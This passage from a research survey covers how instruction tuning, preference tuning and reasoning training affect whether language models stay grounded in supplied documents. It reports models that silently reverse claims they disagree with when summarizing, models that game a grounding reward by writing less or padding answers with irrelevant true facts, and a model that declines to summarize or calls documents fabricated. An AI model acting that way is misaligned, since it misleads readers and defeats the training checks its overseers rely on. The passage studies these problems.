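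*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless adds ConFiQA, the set of questions with altered passages, to its training data to teach models to rely on retrieved evidence over memory. Given the loss on SQuAD, developers who do this should also test their model on ordinary, accurate documents.

Filtering out the easy examples is less drastic, but it lowered the average score on standard tests. It also isn't always possible, because many instruction sets combine the request and its context in one block of text, with no simple way to hide the context and see whether the model can answer without it.

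### The chat template

A tuned model can also get worse at finding information that doesn't contradict anything it knows. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* by hiding a sentence about eating a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park in a long, unrelated text. They gave each model 400 versions, varying the length of the text and the position of the sentence, and counted how many of the sentence's keywords the model repeated.

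One study compared official instruction-tuned models from five families with their base versions. Most tuned models missed more keywords than their base versions did, but only when the prompt used a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's text from the assistant's. Without the markers, the tuned models found much more of the sentence, and some did better than their base versions.

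For example, Llama 2 13B Chat missed 7.9% of the keywords with the template and 4.2% without it. Llama 2 7B Chat missed only 0.8% with it and 0.3% without it. The models could therefore still find the sentence after tuning, but the usual format for talking to an assistant made them do so less often.

Wang and colleagues found that the template reduced attention to the user's text and increased attention to the assistant's own words. In a retrieval system, the user's text normally includes the documents. When they manually increased attention to this text, the share of keywords that Llama 2 13B Chat found rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, but the score on a test that requires calculations with facts from a passage fell from 46.2 to 45.8. Attention therefore seems to be only part of the explanation, and increasing it can interfere with other skills.

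The sample prompt in Stolfo's paper is plain text without chat markers. If the tuned models received it in that form, Stolfo's comparison didn't test the condition in which Wang and colleagues saw the loss. Ordinary users of an assistant can't avoid that condition, because chat services add the chat template automatically.

### How many training examples need their context?

Wang and colleagues also trace the problem to examples that a model can answer without the user's text. To estimate how common these are, they scored each training response from 0 to 1 based on how much attention a small tuned model paid to the user's text while processing the response. They counted responses that scored above 0.6 as dependent on their context. In three widely used instruction sets, these made up only 10% of responses (ShareGPT), 18% (UltraChat) and 23% (WizardLM).

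The percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. WizardLM's share would be 34% at a cutoff of 0.5 and 6% at 0.8. A response can also draw on the user's text without being grounded in a document, for example when it rewrites an email, so the share of examples that teach a model to read a source carefully is probably even smaller.

The study's remedy is to keep all the data but add a special token to the prompts of the context-dependent examples. The model learns to associate this token with closer attention to the user's text, so a user can add it when asking about a document.

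The researchers tested it on three base models with each of the three instruction sets, making nine combinations. Accuracy on SQuAD improved in all nine, by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Llama 2 7B trained on ShareGPT gained the most on the hidden-sentence test, where the share of keywords it found rose from 34% to 70%. However, its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10. Conversation ratings rose in six of the nine combinations and fell in three.

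Wang and colleagues suggest that the token may also pick up other features of the marked examples, such as their style. This is more likely when there are few marked examples, and ShareGPT had the smallest share of them among the three sets. A developer with little document-based training data may therefore need to add more, rather than only label what is already there.

### Tuning with and without documents

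If the training examples explain these results, then a model tuned on requests with documents should use documents more than one tuned on the same requests without them. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They trained two versions of each of three base models on the same 29,000 examples, one with the relevant passages and one without.

They then gave both versions documents and tested them on 11 question sets. In most sets, the score is the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer. In NQ-Conflict, the documents contradict common knowledge, and the expected answer is the one in the documents.

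| Base model | Average of 11 sets, tuned without documents | Average, tuned with documents | NQ-Conflict, tuned without documents | NQ-Conflict, tuned with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Training with documents improved every average score, and the gains were especially large on NQ-Conflict. But on HotpotQA, which requires facts about several entities, Qwen's score fell from 60.0 to 54.2.

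On one question set, the version of Llama 3.1 trained with documents also attended to the documents it was given more than to any other part of the text for 61% of the tokens it wrote, compared with 24% for the version trained without documents. The latter most often attended to its own previous words, which could help an early mistake spread through a long answer.

Groundedness also depends on which text the model is trained to predict, so the same training examples could raise or lower it. Lee and colleagues normally trained the model to predict only the response, with the passage as input. When they trained Llama 3.1 to predict the passage as well, its average score dropped from 61.5 to 55.9, below the 57.7 it scored after training with no documents. On NQ-Conflict, its score fell from 72.3 to 47.0. Their explanation is that predicting the passage makes a model memorize it, whereas predicting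 only the response makes it learn to use the passage.

### Does the benefit extend to long answers?

Most of these tests check whether a response contains a short answer, not whether the sentences around it are grounded, and Stolfo found many of the hallucinations in those sentences. The closest evidence on longer text comes from image descriptions. Lee and colleagues used the same procedure to add image input to both versions of each model, then had the models describe pictures in detail. GPT-4o then split the descriptions into separate facts and checked each one.

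The models originally tuned with documents described images more accurately, although their text training had involved no images. The gap was widest towards the end of a description, where the other models' accuracy declined more. In one example, two models began their descriptions of an arcade machine similarly, but the one tuned without documents then invented two people in the scene, while the other described the machine's buttons.

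This suggests that practice with documents teaches a model a fairly general habit of checking its input, one that lasts beyond the first few facts. But the overall gain was modest. For the Llama 3.1 version, a score combining accuracy and completeness rose from 54.5 to 56.8. An image is also quite different from a set of retrieved paragraphs, so repeating the experiment on ASQA and checking every sentence would give stronger evidence.

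The model tuned with documents stayed ahead as Lee and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents to 20, but its lead shrank. They suggest that a model that relies heavily on its documents is also more easily misled by irrelevant ones.

### When the documents are missing or wrong

In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) studied this drawback in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained the models on multiple-choice questions about health, economics, law and psychology. Each training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the right field, so the amount of useful information varied while the number of documents stayed the same.

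They tested the models on new questions under three conditions, and compared the results as the number of relevant training documents increased:

| Documents in the test | Effect of more relevant documents in training |
|---|---|
| Support the correct answer | Accuracy rises |
| Support a wrong answer | Accuracy falls |
| None | Accuracy falls |

Across model sizes and fields, models that always had useful documents in training did worse when the documents were absent or misleading. Uzunoglu and colleagues call this context addiction. The drop without documents remained when the test used the same prompt format as the training, so an unfamiliar format doesn't fully explain it.

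One of these results looks worse than it would in a study of groundedness, because following a document that supports a wrong answer counts as a failure here. In the tests by Goyal and colleagues, it counts as a success. The models had become more grounded in both good and bad documents, which is an improvement for a system that reads contracts but not for one that reads unreliable web pages.

The two studies' results also seem to conflict on examples where the document agrees with the right answer. These examples eventually weakened reliance on context in one study and strengthened it in the other. A likely reason is that the questions in the Qwen3 study are difficult for models of this size, so the documents often supplied something the models didn't know. Those documents would then have worked like the sentence about Emmy rather than the one about Einstein.

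Uzunoglu and colleagues also investigated where in the model the change happens. Each layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward module. Other research links the feed-forward module to stored facts. They trained three of the smaller Qwen3 models with relevant documents, updating only one type of module at a time. Updating only the attention modules gave better results with supporting documents but made the models easier to mislead. Updating only the feed-forward modules gave better results without documents and made the models harder to mislead.

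This fits another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, who updated only the parts of the attention modules that determine which parts of the text the model attends to. Their model followed the fictional passages more closely, but it didn't improve on the biographies or quotations, and it did worse on standard tests. Developers can therefore shift a model towards documents or memory by choosing which modules to update, but so far every such shift has had a drawback.

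### Mixing examples or using two models

An assistant often has to answer both with and without documents. Lee and colleagues found that their models tuned with documents did worse than their other models when answering from memory. To preserve both skills, they varied the share of training examples that included documents from 0% to 100%, keeping the total number of examples fixed. A larger share generally improved answers with documents and slightly weakened answers without them, and an even split gave the best balance.

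Keeping two separate models worked slightly better than training a single model on mixed data. A rule sent each question to the model tuned with documents if the prompt contained any, and to the other model if it didn't. Averaged over prompts with and without documents, this scored 56.7, compared with 55.6 for the single model. It also worked with small sets of added weights in place of two full models, which needs fewer computing resources.

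The advantage of about one point may not justify the extra complexity for every developer. The rule also depends only on whether there is a document, not on whether the document is relevant or true. If the search returns the wrong page, the question still goes to the model that is more likely to rely on it.

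## What do preference tuning and reasoning training do to groundedness?

Preference tuning can make a model misreport documents that contradict what it learned earlier, although this depends on which responses the training data favors. Models that reason before answering are often better at using documents, but extra reasoning doesn't reliably make their text better supported. Rewarding supported claims directly raises groundedness, partly because models learn to give less information.

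Instruction tuning is now usually the first of three stages. Preference tuning follows, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the training data contains two responses to each request, a preferred response A and a rejected response B. Training widens the margin between them:

margin = ln(new probability of A ÷ old probability of A) − ln(new probability of B ÷ old probability of B)

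The old probabilities come from the model before this stage. The formula doesn't refer to a source, so DPO favors grounded answers only if the preferred responses are better grounded than the rejected ones.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) gives the usual objective as the reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Long training of this kind produces reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

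### Summaries of documents that contradict the model

Zahraei and colleagues built a dataset called FaithConflict to test whether models summarize a document less accurately when they have learned that its main claim is false. It contains 940 pairs of invented research announcements, averaging 264 words. The documents in each pair differ only in that claim. For example, one reports that a large study confirmed that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other reports that it confirmed they should sleep on their stomachs.

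Each model summarized every document in one sentence. A judge model, Qwen 2.5 32B, counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, with or without a separate note of disagreement. The main measure is

gap = faithful summaries of documents the model agrees with (%) − faithful summaries of documents that contradict it (%)

Five people labelled 100 of the summaries, and their majority verdict on faithfulness matched the judge's every time.

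The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points across all 22 checkpoints (saved versions of models). Poor reading can't explain it, because every checkpoint faithfully summarized at least 94% of the documents it agreed with. The gap was also close to zero for contested questions on which the models had no firm answer, such as whether immigration lowers wages. Within a model family, it was usually larger for larger models, as in other tests with contradictory documents.

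The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 models from each stage of training, which makes it possible to see when the gap appears:

| Model | Gap after instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

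The gap at least doubled at the DPO stage in all four models, and reinforcement learning changed it little.

The errors also became harder to notice. When a document contained a harmful or prejudiced claim, Tulu 3 70B reversed the claim without comment in 6.2% of its summaries before DPO and 46.9% after. In a similar case from GPT-4o, the document reported that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, and the summary said that a study had found no evidence of such harm. The summary is closer to the truth about families, but it misrepresents the document in a way that a reader who sees only the summary can't detect.

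### Is DPO itself the cause?

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that faithful summaries of harmful claims are often the rejected responses in preference data, so the model learns to avoid writing such summaries. They tested part of this explanation by training their own versions of Llama 3.1 8B with and without the safety-related examples.

With all the data, the gap was 9.7 points after instruction tuning, and DPO added 12.1, for a total of 21.8. Without the safety examples, the total fell only to 20.2. The gap fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points on sensitive claims but rose from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. Safety examples therefore explain some of the gap on sensitive topics, but most of the overall gap has another source.

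The preference signal itself may make answers less grounded in some cases. Researchers gave Tulu 3's reward model, which scores responses according to learned preferences, pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses written from templates. It preferred the faithful response in 97% of pairs on contested questions and 79% on sensitive claims, but only 23% on false statements of fact, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. A preference for true statements is usually desirable, but here it lowers the score of a response that accurately reports a false document.

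Zahraei and colleagues also started from the instruction-tuned Tulu 3 8B and repeated DPO with 1,119 new pairs, all of which preferred a faithful summary of a contradictory document. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the ordinary DPO version under the same conditions, so the choice of preference data clearly matters. The new pairs prevented most of the increase, but the gap was still larger than the 6.3 points the instruction-tuned model had before either kind of DPO. The researchers didn't measure how the change affected the model's safety or other abilities.

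Telling a model to report only what the document states often helped. It raised GPT-4o's share of faithful summaries of contradictory documents from 79% to 96%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 83% to 97%. But it lowered the share for four of the 15 checkpoints tested. Gemma 3 12B fell from 87% to 80%, largely because the instruction also ruled out separate notes. The model had been using these notes to disagree with sensitive claims while still reporting them accurately.

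### Reasoning aloud about a document

According to the paper's figures, asking a model to think step by step before summarizing widened the gap for 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest increase, from 26.1 to 40.7 points. But the gap narrowed for another large model, the DPO checkpoint of Tulu 3 70B, from 31.2 to 26.1 points.

The gap can also stay the same while faithfulness falls for both kinds of document. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap stayed at about 32 points, but its rate of faithful summaries fell from 67% to 10% for documents it disagreed with and from 99% to 42% for documents it agreed with. Its reasoning often included arguments that the document was misinformation, and its summary then described the document as fabricated. The researchers had indeed invented the studies, but the task was to summarize what the studies reported.

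On 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, reasoning aloud had the opposite effect. It reduced the share of unfaithful summaries for all seven models, from an average of 40.9% to 30.5%. Reversed claims were nearly absent with or without reasoning. The posts state their claims less forcefully than the invented announcements, and Zahraei and colleagues think this leads models to soften claims instead of reversing them.

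### What FaithConflict measures

Harmful or prejudiced claims make up 386 of the 940 pairs in FaithConflict, so the overall gap would probably be smaller for ordinary business or reference documents.

Refusals count as unfaithful, even though they contain no ungrounded claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to summarize 19% of the contradictory documents, and these refusals make up more than half of its unfaithful responses. The Tulu 3 models almost never refused, so their increase in unfaithfulness after DPO reflects changes in what the summaries claimed.

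The judge's instructions also count hedging as unfaithful, so a summary can fail for adding "according to the document" to a claim that the document presents as proven. Yet a standard test of groundedness is whether a reader would accept a statement of the form "according to the document, X". A reversed claim fails both tests, so reversals are the most relevant of these results for groundedness.

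Zahraei and colleagues distinguish this failure from hallucination because the models suppress or change something in the document instead of adding to it. A larger gap after DPO therefore doesn't show that the model also invents more details in ordinary answers.

All these results come from one-sentence summaries. When the researchers instead asked the models what each study had concluded, the gap fell slightly after DPO for Tulu 3 8B (from 26.3 to 23.2 points) but rose for the 70B version (from 13.0 to 35.1). DPO's effect on question answering may therefore depend heavily on the model. The researchers did not check any long answers sentence by sentence.

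### Do reasoning models add more unsupported content?

Vectara's *Deepseek R1 hallucinates more than Deepseek V3*, published in early 2025, reported that the reasoning model R1 produced inconsistent summaries 14.3% of the time, much more often than its non-reasoning predecessor V3. On Vectara's newer and harder set of articles, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and R1 all had rates above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%.

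The newer results show that models with strong reasoning ability can still write unfaithful summaries. Because the models compared differ in much more than reasoning, the results don't establish that reasoning caused the errors.

Reasoning models did better in a broader comparison. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared OpenAI's reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 prompted in nine ways. They used 100 documents from each of eight sources, which included news, dialogues, novels and scientific papers. GPT-5 had the highest average faithfulness on both automatic measures, and o1 and o3 also scored higher than GPT-4.1 did with prompts that made it reason explicitly.

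Human raters scored GPT-5's faithfulness at 4.42, compared with 3.98 for a GPT-4.1 system that extracted important sentences and then summarized them. A model judge gave all five systems in that comparison between 4.96 and 4.99, so its scores alone would not have shown the difference. GPT-5 was also the most complete of the five but the least concise.

Some of the prompts for GPT-4.1 caused errors by splitting up the source. In one case, a cooking guide recommended cutting vegetables into 2 to 3 inch pieces for cooking, but allowed longer pieces for eating raw. GPT-4.1 summarized the guide in separate chunks, then combined the summaries and gave 2 to 3 inches as the length for all vegetables, omitting the condition that they were to be cooked.

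Reasoning also helps when an answer has to be worked out from the text. *MemoReason* (2026) compared two versions of OLMo 3 7B on questions that required arithmetic, inference or reasoning about time using supplied texts. The reasoning version's accuracy was 15.0 percentage points higher than the instruction-tuned version's when the texts described real facts, and 12.6 points higher when the facts were fictitious. The shared model family and size make this a closer comparison than most, but it measures correct answers rather than unsupported sentences.

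A model can also give a correct final answer after invented reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) studied small reasoning models on question sets with passages that contain the necessary evidence, and found more unsupported content in the models' reasoning than in their answers. Training that rewards only the final answer would still reward a correct answer with invented reasoning, so the paper proposes rewarding faithful steps as well.

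### Does more thinking help?

Many current models let users choose how much reasoning to do, which gives a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. The results vary with the task:

| Model and task | Measure | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, references related to 1,000 papers | Verified references | 78.3% | not reported | 84.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, questions on texts about real facts | Correct answers | 90.8% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
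| Gemini 3 Flash, questions about multimedia sources | Attribution score | 69.7 | not reported | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summaries of scientific papers | Consistency score | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

The first row comes from *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026). It covers references the model produced, not answers from documents it was given, and a verified reference may still not support the claim attached to it. The second row is from *MemoReason*, and the third is from *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026). In that third paper, Gemini 3 Pro gained 6.1 points from low to high effort, while Gemini 3 Flash's score fell.

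In the last row, which comes from Yuan and Zhang, Gemini's score fell from 0.98 to 0.75, but on the same summaries their other automatic measure of faithfulness was highest at the highest reasoning setting. With 100 documents and two measures that disagree, the fall is weak evidence that long reasoning hurt Gemini. The evidence for GPT-5 is more consistent, since both measures fell as its reasoning setting rose, although one fell only slightly. Yuan and Zhang suggest that too much reasoning encourages the model to elaborate on the source when it should be condensing it.

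Fan and colleagues similarly found that turning on thinking reduced hallucinations on HalluHard, but that more reasoning effort didn't necessarily reduce them further. Together, these tests suggest that some reasoning helps models find and combine evidence, but they give little reason to choose the highest setting just to improve groundedness.

Longer reasoning may make hallucination more likely when the answer isn't available. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated more when it reasoned for longer because it attempted more questions from memory. In one case it declined to answer at low effort, but at higher effort it kept returning to a guess until it treated the guess as established. On a set of short factual questions, the wrong answer the model eventually gave first appeared 46% of the way through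 its reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that reasoning models are worse than other models at recognizing and declining unanswerable questions. If the same is true when models are given documents, reasoning could improve answers when the documents contain the relevant facts but make models fabricate more often when those facts are missing.

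How a model is trained to reason probably matters as much as whether it is trained to reason at all. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, describes evidence that training on examples followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, whereas using only one of the two tends to increase it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points to the choice of tasks, since reinforcement learning mostly rewards success at mathematics and coding, often without regard to whether long answers are factual.

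### Rewarding supported claims

The obvious remedy is to reward support itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tested this on two small reasoning models, using 2,000 prompts with documents and 2,000 without. A judge checked each sentence against the document, or against general knowledge if there was no document. The simplest reward was

G = 1 if every factual sentence is supported, and 0 otherwise

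A model can earn this reward by saying very little. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a list of points that a good answer to each question should cover, some required and some optional. Covering all the required points gives a coverage score C of 0.8, and optional points can add up to 0.2 more. One of their mixed rewards was

reward = 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × R

R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has four required points and no optional ones. Leaving out R, three possible answers would earn the following:

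| Answer | Grounding-only reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Covers one point, fully supported | 1 | 0.58 |
| Covers all four points, fully supported | 1 | 0.82 |
| Covers all four points, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.32 |

Under the grounding-only reward, the complete answer scores no higher than the short one and is more likely to contain an error that forfeits the whole reward. The mixed reward also counts completeness and gives some credit to a good answer that contains a mistake.

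The results on four tests of long answers, only some of which supply documents, show the difference:

| Model and training reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage score, out of 100 | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before this training | 21% | 46 | 16.0 |
| Grounding only | 41% | 33 | 11.7 |
| Grounding and coverage | 26% | 48 | 23.0 |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 27% | 50 | 24.9 |
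| Coverage only | 10% | 55 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B, before this training | 21% | 36 | 19.4 |
| Grounding only | 51% | 16 | 8.6 |
| Grounding and coverage | 50% | 46 | 17.3 |
| Grounding, coverage and preference | 38% | 46 | 17.8 |
| Coverage only | 15% | 53 | 34.5 |

The grounding-only reward roughly doubled the share of fully grounded answers for both models, but the answers became shorter and left out more of the important points.

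Shorter answers could explain much of the improvement. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, Qwen's original 21% share of fully grounded answers would imply a chance of about 91% per sentence. Cutting the answers from 16.0 to 11.7 sentences would then raise that share to about 32% without making any sentence more reliable, which is a little over half of the gain. For the DeepSeek model, the same calculation gives a share of 50%, which is almost the whole gain. These figures are approximate, but Wang and colleagues also found that the share of supported claims changed much less during Qwen's training than the share of fully grounded answers did.

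Rewarding length and general quality isn't a dependable fix. Wang and colleagues added small bonuses for supported sentences and for answers that a judge preferred. Qwen's answers grew to 19.9 sentences, but its coverage score stayed slightly below its starting value. The DeepSeek model still wrote only 8.9 sentences, with a coverage score of 22. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that a model can also exploit a reward for factuality and detail by adding true but irrelevant statements. For example, an answer about the Brisbane Broncos' last premiership could be rewarded for facts about the city of Brisbane.

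The explicit list of points worked better. When grounding and coverage were rewarded together, the DeepSeek model had almost as many fully grounded answers as with the grounding-only reward, but wrote twice as many sentences and had nearly three times the coverage score. Qwen gained less, with its share of fully grounded answers rising only from 21% to 26%, but its answers also became longer and more complete.

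The choice of reward also affected tasks with no source to follow. In creative writing, Qwen's answers beat those of a fixed comparison model 21% of the time before this training. The rate fell to 11% with the grounding-only reward and rose to 29% with the reward that combined grounding, coverage and preference.

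## Why do correct answers still contain hallucinated content?

An answer counts as correct if it contains one expected string, but it is usually several sentences long. Models often write some of those sentences from memory, which is less reliable for minor details than for well-known facts. An unsupported claim also tends to be followed by another. Citations don't always expose these claims, and common grading methods don't penalize them.

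### Right names in wrong sentences

Stolfo inspected the ungrounded sentences in correct answers and found many that contain the expected names but connect them in false or nonsensical ways. A string test accepts these sentences because it checks only whether the expected names appear. For example, if the question were who did the artwork for Pink Floyd's *The Wall*, the test would accept "Gerald Scarfe had nothing to do with it" as correct.

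The test also ignores everything outside the matching words. In Falcon 180B's answer about *The Wall*, the first sentence names Scarfe and earns the full score, so the invented hammer in the second doesn't lower it. The question about Adriana Trigiani asked where she works, and only the last of the answer's three sentences gives the place. Deleting the false sentence about her birthplace would improve the answer but leave its score unchanged.

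Correct answers contain hallucinations partly because of how "correct" is defined. If it meant that every sentence had support, no correct answer would contain a hallucination, but the models would still have written the same text. The string test explains why these answers count as correct, but not why models write the false parts.

Some false sentences consist almost entirely of words from the documents. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about telling natural earthquakes from human-made ones. According to the documents, explosions produce relatively large P waves (a type of seismic wave) and relatively small surface waves. The model attributed this pattern to natural earthquakes instead.

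Chen and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported sentences and found that 72% contained facts that the documents didn't mention, while 14% combined material from the documents incorrectly. A sentence could fall into both groups.

### Adding details from memory

Chen and colleagues took their questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They gave each model three or four snippets of about 100 words each. GPT-3.5's answers averaged between 172 and 185 words, roughly half the combined length of the snippets. An answer that long has to use a large part of the supplied text or add something else. Instruction tuning on long responses encourages answers of this length.

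The study compared documents from three sources: human searches, automatic Bing searches, and searches by WebGPT, a model trained to look things up on the web. A manual check of 20 questions measured how often each source provided enough information for an answer. The last two columns show the share of sentences that the documents supported, according to the entailment model that Stolfo used.

| Who or what found the documents | Enough information to answer | GPT-3.5 | Alpaca 7B |
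|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 85% | 74% | 60% |
| People | 50% | 65% | 47% |
| Bing | 45% | 49% | 39% |

Models wrote more unsupported sentences when the documents were less complete. Completeness can't be the only factor, because the human and Bing searches provided enough information at similar rates, yet the share of GPT-3.5's sentences that were supported differed by 17 points between them. The completeness figures are rough because they come from only 20 questions.

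A model can add a fact that is true and useful but missing from the documents. One user asked how money gets from their pocket, through the stock market, to a business. The model's answer included the relevant fact that people can buy shares through a broker or an online platform, but the documents did not cover where to buy shares.

*Lost-in-the-Later* (Tao, Hiatt and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of an answer comes from the supplied text. It gave six models up to 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked them to write about the topic. It then split each answer into individual facts and used an entailment model to check which ones the text supported.

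As the text got longer, this share levelled off at 70% to 75% for most models in English. For two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3 235B, it reached only about 55%. Tao and colleagues suggest that these models' longer, step-by-step answers drift away from the text.

Not all of the unsupported content is hallucinated. Tao and colleagues classify everything that the text doesn't support as parametric knowledge, whether it is a true fact, an inference or an invention. Their basic prompt also didn't rule out outside facts.

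Some of the supported content could have come from memory too, since the models' training data almost certainly included Wikipedia. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that WebGPT's documents supported 22% to 23% of the sentences that GPT-3.5 and Alpaca wrote without seeing any documents.

But memory can't account for most of the supported content. On 20 topics, Tao and colleagues swapped names to make every sentence in the text false. The share of each answer that the text supported fell only from 76% to 65% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 72% to 69% for GPT-4o. A model that wrote mainly from memory would rarely have matched these altered facts.

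Answers that drew more on the text were also more factual. This is unsurprising when the text comes from Wikipedia, but it fits the idea that models are less reliable when they add their own details.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why memory fails on details. They prove that, in a simplified setting, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because they appear so often in the training data.

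This could explain why a correct answer comes with false details. People often ask about facts that many texts repeat, while the surrounding details, such as a film director's birthplace, may appear in far fewer. The proof doesn't cover models that are given documents to read, so applying it to Stolfo's answers is an inference.

Instructions can reduce these additions. Tao and colleagues told models to use only the supplied information and to draw evenly on all parts of it. In a later version of the study, they report that their prompts improved grounding in the text by an average of 12% across English, Spanish and Danish.

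### Why support fails near the end

Unsupported content tends to come late in an answer. Chen and colleagues found that the last sentence was almost twice as likely to lack support as the others, and the difference was even larger in answers from commercial AI search engines. Tao and colleagues found that the share of content from outside the text rose towards the end, especially when models had only 10 or 20 sentences to work from. An answer that opens with the requested fact and continues with background can therefore be correct even if its later sentences lack support.

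In tests by Tao and colleagues, models added outside content while part of the supplied text remained unused, so they hadn't simply run out of source material. They used the first quarter of the text most and the last quarter least. The fact that Wikipedia articles put the main facts first doesn't explain this pattern, because putting the sentences in random order changed it by only about 5%.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) proposes three possible reasons why longer answers are less accurate:

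- Error propagation: a mistake in one part of the answer leads to mistakes in later parts.
- Long context: the model has to take more and more earlier text into account, which makes it harder to stay coherent and accurate.
- Facts exhaustion: the model uses its most reliable knowledge first, and a longer answer forces it to include details it is less sure of.

Facts exhaustion would make late claims less reliable even if all the earlier claims were correct, whereas error propagation would make a claim less reliable mainly when it follows a mistake. Researchers can therefore look for error propagation by comparing claims that follow a mistake with claims that don't.

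### One error tends to follow another

*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then invented a biography to match. Repeated attempts produced similar biographies, which made the error look like settled knowledge. But the model gave inconsistent answers when asked about the person's profession in a separate conversation.

In one test, a model writes a long answer, splits it into claims, and then answers up to three questions about each claim without seeing the original text. A score of 1 means these separate answers never contradict the long one. Qwen2 scored 0.95 on LongFact, which covers mostly popular topics, but only 0.70 on biographies of lesser-known people. GPT-4o scored 0.97 on LongFact and 0.93 on the biographies.

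Models therefore make claims in long answers that they contradict when asked about them separately. The test doesn't show that an earlier error caused each of these claims, and each model judged its own contradictions.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how often one error follows another. Models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families wrote long answers from memory. A Claude model then split most of these answers into claims and searched the web to label each claim as supported or unsupported. The main measure for consecutive claims is

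relative risk = (unsupported rate after an unsupported claim) ÷ (unsupported rate after a supported claim)

A model that knows nothing about a topic would make several errors in a row even if no error caused another. To limit this problem, Chakrabarti used only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. The table shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, an expanded set of LongFact questions. The last column gives the odds ratios calculated from the two rates.

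| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Relative risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.4 |

In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8B model, it was 1.71 times as likely. But the smallest model's relative risk couldn't exceed about 1.35 (1 ÷ 0.74), because 74% of its claims were unsupported even after a supported claim. The odds ratio, which has no such ceiling, rises sharply between the two smallest models and then hardly changes, so the evidence that compounding keeps growing with model size is weaker than it looks from the relative risks.

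Greedy decoding didn't remove the effect. On a subset of 32 prompts, the relative risks under greedy decoding were between 1.4 and 2.1 and didn't rise steadily with model size.

Using only mixed answers also doesn't fully rule out gaps in knowledge. A model may have learned about a person's career but not their childhood. Errors about the childhood would then cluster without causing each other. Splitting one false sentence into several claims could also turn a single mistake into a run of errors.

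### Do larger models deteriorate faster?

Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable because their answers deteriorate faster. The evidence is the relative rise in unsupported claims from the start of an answer to the end. These are the figures for LongFact++, with the approximate rate at the end calculated from the other two:

| Model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points |
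|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
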